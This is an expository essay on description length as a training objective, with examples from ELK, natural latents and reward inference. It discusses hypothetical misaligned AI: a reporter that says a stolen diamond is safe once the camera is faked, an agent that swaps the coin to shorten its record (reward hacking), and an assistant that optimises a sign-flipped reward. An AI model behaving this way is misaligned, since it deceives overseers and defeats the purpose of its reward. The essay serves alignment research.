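# Description length as a training objective, and the unintended encodings that satisfy it

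## What it means to reward a short description

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed code. Several proposals for training or interpreting AI systems reward a model for keeping that number small, in the hope that the shortest description will use the concepts its designer had in mind. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case where it would not. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The designers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and keep the shortest reporter that gets those cases right. They want a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor represents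 as true. But a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe on seeing the footage, does just as well on those cases, and it takes fewer bits to write down if the predictor is large enough and its concepts are different enough from human ones. If a thief then tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor's internal state reflects the theft.

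### Code length and log loss

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a record of events, and they have agreed beforehand on how probable each event is. The best code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p: one bit for a fair coin landing heads, three bits for a one-in-eight event, and 0.32 bits for an event with an 80% chance. An event can take a fraction of a bit because the message is encoded as a whole. Arithmetic coding does this by narrowing an interval in proportion to the probability of each successive event, then sending one number from inside the final interval (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023, *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*). The entire message is at most about two bits longer than the ideal total.

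In machine learning, the same quantity is called log loss, or cross-entropy loss. It is minus the log of the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains that lowering a classifier's loss on a set of labels is therefore the same as shortening the code for those labels.

Bob can decode the message only if he has the same model as Alice. If she learned her model from data he has not seen, she also has to get the model to him, which takes more bits.

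### Two-part codes and a bent coin

The most direct remedy is a two-part code, in which Alice first sends a model H and then sends the data D encoded with the help of that model. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes this sum or the length of an equivalent code.

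Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the results of 1,000 coin flips, 800 of which were heads. A code built for a fair coin uses one bit per flip, or 1,000 bits. A code built for an 80% chance of heads uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 for each tail, or about 722 bits. But Bob also needs to know the bias to decode the flips. If he and Alice have agreed on a list of 32 evenly spaced biases, she can name one in 5 bits. The entry nearest 80% is close enough that using it lengthens the encoded flips by only a small fraction of a bit, so the full message takes about 727 bits.

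Alice could send the bias to more decimal places, but that would lengthen her message with digits that 1,000 flips cannot determine. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that a continuous parameter has no code length until someone chooses a finite precision. For well-behaved models with k parameters and N data points, the leading term in the parameters' code length is (k/2) log₂ N bits, which is almost exactly 5 bits for one parameter and 1,000 flips.

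The five bits for the parameter can change which model gives the shorter description. Suppose the coin had come up heads 520 times in 1,000 flips. The fitted bias shortens the data to about 999 bits, but adding 5 for the parameter brings the total to 1,004, which is longer than the fair coin's 1,000. The fitted bias gives a shorter total only when there are about 542 or more heads, or 458 or fewer. Counting the model's length also rules out a model that gives probability one to exactly the sequence that occurred. That model needs no bits for the data, so it would always win if only the data's length counted. But specifying that one sequence out of all possible ones takes 1,000 bits, so the total is no shorter than the fair coin's.

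The list of 32 biases in this example was arbitrary. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, regards this arbitrariness as the main weakness of simple two-part codes. A hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so whoever picks the code for hypotheses can influence which one is selected.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

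One option is to write descriptions in the most general code available, a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine, which is one that can run any program. A very short program can output 10,000 digits that repeat 0001, but a string of 10,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself.

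The choice of machine matters little when the data are long enough. By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Grünwald warns that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so anyone who uses the idea has to approximate it. He also warns that on small samples the constant can be larger than the differences between hypotheses, in which case the winner may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. Designers often face this second problem when they compare two descriptions of a concept that are similar in length.

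A code over models also defines a probability distribution over them, by the same conversion between bits and probabilities. A simplicity prior gives a model of length L a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so the weight halves with each extra bit. If one model is 10 bits longer than a rival, its prior probability is about a thousand times lower, and it has to encode the data in 10 fewer bits to match the rival's total length. Minimising the length of a two-part code is therefore the same calculation as finding the most probable model given the data under the matching prior.

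### Predict-as-you-go codes, and how well neural networks compress

Prequential coding conveys the model without stating it. Alice and Bob start from the same default model, use it to encode a little data, update it by the same rule, and repeat. For the coin, a workable rule after seeing h heads in t flips is to set the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(t + 2). The first flip takes one bit. As the flips accumulate, the estimate settles near 80%, and each flip comes to take as many bits as it would for someone who knew the bias all along. The total for the 1,000 flips is again about 727 bits, and it does not depend on the order of the heads and tails, a property that *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) notes for codes of this type. Poor early predictions add about five bits compared with the code someone could have used in hindsight, and this excess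 is called the regret of the prequential code.

Alice's choice of code makes no real difference for the coin, but it makes an enormous difference for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), to someone who already has the images. Their variational code sends each weight of the network as a probability distribution, with vaguer weights needing fewer bits, and training directly minimises the resulting length. Their prequential code uses ordinary training, repeated on growing portions of the data.

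| Code for the labels | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no learning | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

(For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text gives 24.1.) Writing out the weights doesn't compress the labels, because the weights alone take far more bits than the labels do. The variational code does compress them, but poorly, even though training directly minimises its length. On CIFAR-10, the best variational network classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, while the prequential code took about half as many bits and used a network that was right 93% of the time. This was a surprise in 2018 because it meant that a network with millions of parameters could still be a short description of its data. The same work shows that low training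 loss alone doesn't mean a network has compressed its data, since networks can memorise completely random labels, which no code can shorten by more than a trivial amount.

A prequential length covers data and model together, and Blier and Ollivier had only an informal argument for how much of it belongs to the model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the spread of weights that the training algorithm would produce on the same inputs with varying labels. The theorem assumes that the network nearly fits its training labels but that its weights don't come close to identifying those labels, which nobody can check directly for a realistic network. In experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92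 with the gap between performance on training data and on held-out data. This is good evidence that shorter models predict better on more data of the same kind, though it doesn't show what any variable inside them stands for.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025; ICLR 2026), Shaw, Cohan and colleagues return to the two-part code and the arbitrary choice that Grünwald complained of. They prove that Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, admit description lengths with a guarantee like Kolmogorov complexity's. As the limits on the network's size grow, the shortest achievable length comes within a constant of any other two-part code's, whatever the dataset. The proof builds a Transformer whose fixed weights interpret a program supplied as a prefix to the input, so the model's description length is the program's length plus a constant. They also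 construct a version of the objective to which ordinary gradient-based training can be applied.

Their small test used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, to see whether a network trained on short strings could handle longer ones. A solution the researchers built by hand had a model cost of about 870 bits and was right on every longer string. Training on the same objective from random starting weights produced a network with a model cost of 2.8 million bits. That network was perfect on the training strings but right on only 60.4% of the longer ones, slightly above the 56.4% from standard training. The objective favoured the hand-built solution by a factor of several thousand, but the optimiser never got near it. Showing that a description is the shortest therefore doesn't show that training will find it.

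### What gets shortened

"Reward a short description" can mean several things, depending on what the designer holds fixed. Ordinary training on log loss shortens the description of the data given the model, but doesn't count the length of the model itself. Pruning a network, rounding its weights or adding a complexity penalty shortens the description of the model, and a two-part code measures the sum of both lengths.

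In the vault example, the length penalty applies only to the reporter, which translates the predictor's concepts into human words. The predictor already exists, so its size isn't counted. Even an efficient predictor may need a long translation, because compressing camera footage doesn't require concepts that have short translations into statements about diamonds.

The designer can also reward an agent when the world it acts on is easy to describe, for instance by rewarding observations that the agent's own model predicts well. The data are fixed in the other cases, but here the agent can shorten the description by changing the data.

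### Why a short description might carry meaning

The case for optimism starts from Grünwald's observation that any regularity in data can be used to compress it. He gives the example of a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Listing every number takes more space than stating the coefficients of the quadratic that Newton's law implies, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. Finding that shorter description means finding something real about falling bodies. Similarly, a grammar of English shortens the description of every grammatical sentence that follows.

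Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this idea to neural networks, which reach low loss by compressing their training data. One way to compress data is to represent the process that generated it. If a diamond's position explains thousands of video frames, a variable for that position should shorten the description by more than it adds.

The argument shows that a good compressor will use the diamond's effect on the footage. It does not show that the compressor will do so through a variable that means "diamond", or that a second model reading the first will pick out that variable, as the designer hopes. People's concepts are one way to describe the world's regularities, and a shorter way may exist. MDL was not designed to rule this out. Grünwald counts it as a strength of the method that it makes sense whether or not any "true" model exists, and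 the benefit he promises is good prediction of unseen data.

### Three ways the hope can fail

We can sort the failures by how the length of the intended encoding compares with the alternatives. In the intended encoding, each variable stands for what the designer takes it to stand for. This encoding may be the same length as another, or longer. It may also be the shortest, but the system may then alter the thing being described.

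Two encodings can easily have the same description length. Suppose someone flips two coins, one favouring heads and one favouring tails, and a model explains the results with a latent (unobserved) variable for which coin is in use. The value 1 could stand for either coin. Swapping the labels throughout leaves every probability unchanged and adds no bits, so rewarding brevity cannot favour the designer's reading. Here the designer can tell which value stands for which coin by checking one flip labelled with its coin. Identifying the intended encoding is harder when the tied encodings agree on everything the designer can check but differ later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks with equal training performance can compute their answers in different ways and so generalise differently.

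An unintended description can be strictly shorter than the intended one, as with the coin that landed heads 520 times in 1,000 flips. If that coin really is slightly bent, the shortest description of the flips is still "a fair coin", which is false. More data would help, because at 52% heads the bent-coin model becomes the shorter one after roughly 5,400 flips. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a counterpart in Bayesian learning, where the quantity to minimise is approximately nℓ + λ log n, with n the number of samples, ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. When n is small, this quantity can be lower for a simple solution with a worse loss than for an accurate but complex one, and they worry that the simple solution may be the misaligned one. The vault example is worse than either, because more training questions of the same sort would not help. The human simulator answers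 all of them exactly as the direct translator does, so its description stays shorter.

Only a system that can act can shorten a description by changing the thing described. Suppose an agent can choose the coin and is rewarded for a short record of the next 1,000 flips. However closely it studies the bent coin, it will still need around 720 bits. If it swaps in a coin with two heads, the prequential code from earlier needs about 10. The agent describes the new coin correctly, and its concepts may be exactly the ones the designer wanted, but the designer wanted it to understand the original coin. This is closely related to reward hacking, where a system gets its reward without the outcome the reward was meant to track.

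## What can be proved about code length and meaning

Suppose the vault holds a lamp as well as the diamond. Let D be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is not, and let L be 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. D and L are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One system stores the pair (D, L). Another stores (D xor L, L), where D xor L is 1 when D and L differ and 0 when they match.

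| Diamond | Lamp | Stored as (D, L) | Stored as (D xor L, L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | off | 00 | 00 |
| absent | on | 01 | 11 |
| present | off | 10 | 10 |
| present | on | 11 | 01 |

Both codes take two bits, and no code can average fewer, because the four states are equally likely. Neither loses any information, since the xor of the second code's two bits is D. The first bit of the second code is a fair coin independent of the lamp, just as D is, so no statistical test on the stored bits can tell the codes apart. But that bit has a different meaning from D, because it records whether exactly one of "the diamond is present" and "the lamp is on" is true.

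A designer who assumes that the first bit means "diamond present" will misread the second code exactly when the lamp is on. If the lamp was off every time she checked the vault in person, she will have found no errors.

She could count the length of the whole model, but that may not break the tie. A model of the camera footage has to turn the stored bits into pixels. If the diamond's pixels depend on D, the second code needs an extra instruction to compute D, which makes its program slightly longer. But if the vault also has a warning light that comes on when D xor L is 1, the first code needs an extra instruction too, and the codes are tied again. The length of each instruction also depends on the programming language.

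### The invariance theorem and its constant

The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x on machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V's language, written in U's language, with length c. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x makes a U program for x, so the shortest U program for x is at most c longer than the shortest V program. The same argument with U and V swapped gives a constant for the other direction.

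The constant can be large enough to reverse which of two encodings is shorter. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits each way, an intended encoding that is 50 bits shorter than a rival on one machine could be as much as 1,950 bits longer on the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could pick a language in which the answer they favour has the code "0" and every other answer has an extremely long code. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

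A model that predicts better can overcome such a handicap. If it saves a hundredth of a bit per observation, it makes up 2,000 bits after 200,000 observations. But when two encodings make identical predictions, as (D, L) and (D xor L, L) do, the difference in their code lengths depends only on the language, however much footage the designer collects.

### Independent factors that no objective can single out

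The same problem arises with continuous variables. People who train neural networks on unlabelled images often want a disentangled representation, in which each internal variable tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's position or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a representation can't be identified from the images alone.

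Their theorem applies to any two or more independent factors z that have a probability density. For any such z, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, yet make each coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. A rotation does this for two standard Gaussian factors. If z₁ is an object's position and z₂ its brightness, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and each mixes position with brightness. A network that first undoes the rotation will generate exactly the same images from the mixed variables. For factors that aren't Gaussian, we can match each factor's percentiles to those of a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

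Both models give every image the same probability, so the images have the same code length under each. As in the vault, the theorem doesn't count the length of the program that turns the variables into images. Undoing a rotation takes extra instructions, so a preference for short programs could distinguish between the models. Locatello and colleagues allow for this when they conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions about the model have to favor some solutions over others, and the favored solution has to match how the data arose. A penalty on program length favors some solutions but can't guarantee that match.

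They also ran experiments on more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used six training objectives intended to encourage disentangling, six penalty strengths for each, 50 random seeds and seven image collections. The images were artificial, so the researchers knew the true factors and could score each network against them using six measures.

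On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, which was often enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one. Training largely achieved what the objectives directly rewarded, in that variables sampled from the networks' codes were uncorrelated. But people normally use the average code for an image as its representation, and for most of the methods a stronger penalty made the variables in that average code more correlated.

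Locatello and colleagues then tried to pick out the good runs without labels. One score they tried was the evidence lower bound, which, with its sign reversed, is an upper bound on the bits needed to encode an image given the model. If short codes used the intended variables, runs that did better on this score should have been more disentangled. Some of the label-free scores correlated with disentanglement, but in no consistent pattern. Reusing settings that had worked on a labelled dataset helped little. On a different dataset, the reused setting matched or beat a random choice 59.3% of the time when judged by the same measure, and 54.9% of the time when the measure changed as well.

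The experiment is fairly strong evidence against relying on the code length of the data alone, at least for simple images and the single architecture tested. None of the objectives counted the bits in the network's weights, so the experiment does not show whether a full two-part code would have done better.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and plans

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of the whole description, using Kolmogorov complexity. They ask whether an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation could work out what she wants. They model the person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and the planner turns a reward function into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R gives her actual behaviour.

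Without a preference for simplicity, an observer cannot infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, because any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, that whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss. The usual remedy is to prefer short descriptions. Several pairs of planner and reward function fit the behaviour of someone who means to exercise but usually watches television instead.

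| Pair | What it implies about her |
|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | She wants to be fit, and procrastinates |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for doing what she does | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |
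| Reasonable pair with both signs flipped | She wants to be unfit, and plans as if she wanted the opposite |

The middle three pairs in the table are degenerate, meaning that they repeat the behaviour without explaining it. To show that they are short, Armstrong and Mindermann start with the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward gives the behaviour, and a few simple instructions turn the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Flipping both signs is also a short instruction, so the last pair in the table is within c bits of the reasonable one.

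Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a complete account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. After thousands of years of thinking about human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes. This argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

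Critics have replied that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, may be enough. If a person's brain works by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be longer, because they would have to include that program plus a few extra instructions. The proof permits this, since it only shows that the lengths are within c bits of each other. If the reasonable pair were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, a simplicity prior would make it about a million times more probable.

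The critics also object that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be a void, with a law that specifies every later event, or they could list all of history, with laws that do nothing. Physicists can't explain the universe in a few lines either, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

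Defenders of the result answer that physicists want to predict what would happen, including in experiments nobody has run, so with unlimited data and computing power physicists would have nothing left to decide. Someone who could predict everything a person would do in every situation would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. The defenders also point out that the reasonable pair implies a long list of her mistakes and how serious each one is. A program that produces both her behaviour and this list should be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless the list is easy to compute from the behaviour. The critics think this argument assumes its conclusion, because if her behaviour really comes from a planner and a reward, the list adds almost nothing to the program's length.

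The critics are right that nobody has shown the reasonable pair to be longer, but the sign-flipped pair remains a problem even if they are right about everything else. An AI system that learns a person's reward function in order to help her uses the reward without her planner, so with the sign wrong it would work to make her unfit. The choice of sign therefore matters here, unlike in physics, where we could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge without changing any prediction. At most c bits separate the two versions, and which one is shorter may depend on whether the language makes it easier to write "maximise" or "minimise".

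A designer could add the person's own statements as evidence, such as "I'd be exercising if I were more rational." That would probably rule out many of the strange pairs, but only if the designer assumes that people are usually sincere and right about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think people share enough of them to judge each other's mistakes similarly. The critics also doubt that simplicity is sufficient. They suspect that the shortest account of a brain would have many components, and that people would still have to argue over which ones count as the person's wants.

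### Variables that translate between models

So far, a rival model could use any internal variables that reproduce the data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) also require the variables to explain why different parts of the world are correlated. They have empirical reasons to expect some agreement about concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

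In their setup, Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observables X₁ and X₂, such as the footage from two cameras. They may explain the footage with completely different latent variables. Two conditions make one of Alice's latents natural:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because once we know the bias, one set is no help in predicting the other.
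- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph if any small patch of the bicycle shows it.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

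The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it, as long as his also satisfies mediation. Suppose someone who knew Bob's latent could still be unsure of Alice's. Either X₁ or X₂ alone would be enough to determine Alice's latent, so X₁ and X₂ would still share information given Bob's latent, which contradicts mediation.

The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because once either is known, it has no remaining uncertainty to share with the other. To guarantee a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that each observable determines on its own, which is the redundancy condition. So unless she knows more about how Bob thinks, natural latents are the only ones she can be sure of translating from his model.

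Suppose one camera in the vault shows the diamond (D) and the lamp (L), while another shows only the diamond. D is then a natural latent, because we can read it from either camera and, once we know it, the first camera gives no further information about the second. If Bob stores (D xor L, L), Alice can still compute D from his variables.

Brevity also helps here, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator contains at least as much information. Suppose Bob has to predict the second camera from the first through a channel that carries only one bit. He can't send both D xor L and L, and neither alone would tell him whether the second camera shows a diamond. The bit has to be D or its inverse. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents for this reason. This is probably the best theoretical argument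 that compression can recover the intended meaning.

The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The two batches usually agree, except when the bias is close to 50%. Knowing the second majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, so redundancy holds to within 0.058 bits. Mediation by the bias holds exactly. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

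### What natural latents leave open

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be computed from each observable separately and the observables are independent once we know that quantity. Even when one exists, the theorem identifies what information it contains but not how to divide that information into variables. If both cameras in the vault show both the diamond and the lamp, the natural latent is the pair (D, L). But (D xor L, L) contains the same information, so it is equally natural. The theorem also doesn't limit how long or difficult the translation is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

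Small errors can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose two cameras always agree, but one time in a thousand a thief has made both show a diamond that isn't there. The cameras share exactly one variable, whether a diamond appears on screen. Whether the diamond is really there, D, differs from that variable by only about 0.01 bits, so D is also an approximate natural latent, and the theory treats the two as approximately equivalent. But the designer needs to distinguish them, because a human simulator would track what appears on screen and a direct translator would track whether the diamond is there.

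Alice and Bob must also make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier analysis by the theory's developers, describes what can go wrong when they only nearly agree. Alice is almost certain that a channel delivers a million-bit message perfectly, but gives a probability of 2^(−50) to the output being random. Bob is almost certain that the output is random, but gives a probability of 2^(−50) to perfect delivery. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of difference, is only about 50 bits. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks that the two ends of the channel share nothing. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's cannot be computed from Bob's.

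Some readers of this example replied that Alice and Bob have different theories of the channel, so they ought to have different concepts. Two systems trained on overlapping data might never disagree in this way. One partial repair is to build the latents by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. There is a proved but loose bound on how far two agents' latents can then diverge. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives another partial repair. If a latent over a weighted mixture of several models stays natural however we change the weights, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

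The theorem is also narrower than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped, because it needs a deterministic natural latent. Their post accompanying the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, reported a proof that whenever a looser, stochastic kind exists approximately, so does the deterministic kind. They later added an update saying the proof had a fatal flaw.

### Extra evidence from time and interventions

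Other positive results use different information to decide between encodings. One of the oldest concerns linear mixtures. If the data are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors, a learner can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. It can rule out rotated versions because rotating such factors makes them dependent on each other. This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear mixtures, because a learner can convert the factors to Gaussians and then rotate them without making them dependent. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend looking beyond single unlabelled images, to sequences, interactions, and groups of images that share a factor.

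The two encodings of the vault can differ in length when the vault changes over time. Suppose someone sets the lamp at random every minute, while the diamond has only a 1% chance per minute of appearing or disappearing. If a code predicts each variable only from its own past, D takes about 0.08 bits per minute and L takes 1, for a total of 1.08. In the other encoding, D xor L looks like a new coin flip every minute because the lamp is random, so the total is 2 bits and the intended encoding is shorter. This advantage depends on predicting each variable separately. A code that predicted both variables together would take 1.08 bits per minute with either encoding.

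Interventions can help in a similar way. Flipping the lamp switch changes only one variable in (D, L) but both in (D xor L, L). Removing the diamond changes only the first variable in either code. A designer who prefers encodings where each intervention changes as few variables as possible will therefore choose (D, L).

These rules can also select the wrong encoding. Suppose the diamond rests on a switch, so that removing the diamond turns the lamp off. A theft then changes both variables in (D, L), but only the second in (D xor L, L). If thefts are the only interventions the designer observes, her rule will select (D xor L, L), the code she didn't want.

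### The assumption behind the positive results

The negative theorems require a model to reproduce the observations or the behaviour as a whole, but they don't constrain how its internal variables relate to particular parts of the world. The positive theorems assume that the data come in pieces, such as two cameras, successive minutes or separate interventions, and that the intended variable has a special relationship to those pieces. It might be what two places have in common, what develops independently over time, or what one intervention changes on its own. Under that assumption, a preference for short codes can select the right variable, as it did with Bob's one-bit channel. The theorems don't establish whether the assumption is true of diamonds or human wants, which is an empirical question.

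Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) depends on a link between code length and meaning that holds very widely. Ruthenis wants to build a world model that people can read like a large codebase, without building an agent that acts on it. He plans to do this by compressing a large and varied body of data. He expects the shortest lossless description to be a hierarchy in which each higher-level variable captures whatever the variables below it share, so that no information appears twice. This is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents, and he turns to research on them for the theory.

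He would also address the problem of choosing a language by measuring length in one that people can read, such as Python. If some alien set of concepts described the world more briefly, the compressor would have to define those concepts in Python first. The shortest definition should then be a chain of small steps that a person could follow. An opaque neural network would make a long definition, because every parameter would count towards the length.

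Ruthenis expects two main objections. The first is that any powerful world model will be too messy to read. He replies that people already understand their own world models by breaking complicated things into parts. The second is that symbolic methods have a long record of failure. He agrees that they are a poor way to learn, but he needs only the final product to be symbolic, not the learning process. He also identifies three technical problems. He thinks the first, learning abstractions from suitable data, is well understood. The second, recognising a known abstraction in unfamiliar data, still lacks a formal treatment. The third is sorting raw data into suitable sets, and he has only preliminary ideas about how to do it.

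In the vault example, removing all repetition does not select the intended variables, since neither (D, L) nor (D xor L, L) contains any. The agenda works only if the world's structure favours human concepts more than the language and the compressor's shortcuts favour anything else. Ruthenis expects some trouble from "code-golfing", making a program as short as possible at the expense of readability, and hopes that practical adjustments will keep it under control. Even a short chain of definitions may be hard to follow, because the invariance theorem limits the length of a translation but not the time needed to understand it.

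In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also propose an AI that isn't an agent, a "Scientist AI" that would help people do research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, they propose fixing its training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions. This guards against failures like swapping the coin to shorten the record, because changing the world would no longer improve the system's score. But a fixed objective that depends only on predictions would still give (D, L) and (D xor L, L) the same score.

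## Imagined cases in which the shortest model is the wrong one

The vault codes (D, L) and (D xor L, L) took the same number of bits, so a preference for short descriptions did not favor the unintended one. If the unintended model is strictly shorter, the same preference favors it over the intended model. Nobody has proved that this happens in realistic systems. Most of the evidence comes from imagined cases, some with description lengths calculated in bits.

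### ARC's search for counterexamples

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests training rules on paper through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a rule for training a model, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which the rule would select a bad model. The builder can reply that the situation contradicts itself, or that the rule would select the good model after all. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose a new rule.

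The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because a method that works on present systems could fail soon after AI systems surpass people, perhaps without much warning. But the failure must be clear, not borderline. The model must give a plainly wrong answer to a plain question, even though it understands the question and its internal state reflects the right answer. A successful counterexample therefore shows that a rule isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

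### Two reporters with the same training score

The AI system that guards the vault searches possible sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some highly rated plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The reporter is meant to expose those plans.

To compare reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

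The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches space point by point, then checks which of the human's options covers the diamond's position. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, which it runs through a copy of the human's net to work out what a person would conclude.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
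|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A robber fakes the footage and takes it | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The designers can reliably label only cases like the first two. They might collect these cases by letting a weaker AI run the vault, since any tampering it attempts would be obvious. Both reporters then answer every training question correctly. If people mislabel some cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

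Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. In one round of the game, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool the other people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the labels, so a reporter that copies an ordinary observer will make errors. But the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it still fails when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues find similar counterexamples when AI assistants help people learn more about the world. They conclude that the designers need some reason besides the training answers to prefer the direct translator, and brevity is an obvious candidate.

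### A gap of 9,000 bits

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had compared the lengths of the two reporters using figures he made up for illustration. He assumed that the AI has one world model of about a trillion bits and that the reporter is a small addition that extracts answers from it. In his example, the direct translator adds 10,000 bits and the human simulator adds 1,000.

The totals are N + 10,000 and N + 1,000 bits, so the human simulator is 9,000 bits shorter. Under a simplicity prior, it is 2^9,000 (a number with about 2,700 digits) times as probable. The difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total length, but the probability ratio depends only on the number of bits saved.

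Enough evidence could outweigh the prior. Suppose the designers had correct labels for some questions that the human simulator gets wrong, and the simulator assigned each correct label a probability of one in a thousand. Each label would add about 10 bits to the simulator's total description length, so about 900 of them would cancel its advantage. Such labels would be hard to get, because the people supplying them would have to be right about cases where an accurate simulation of those same people is wrong.

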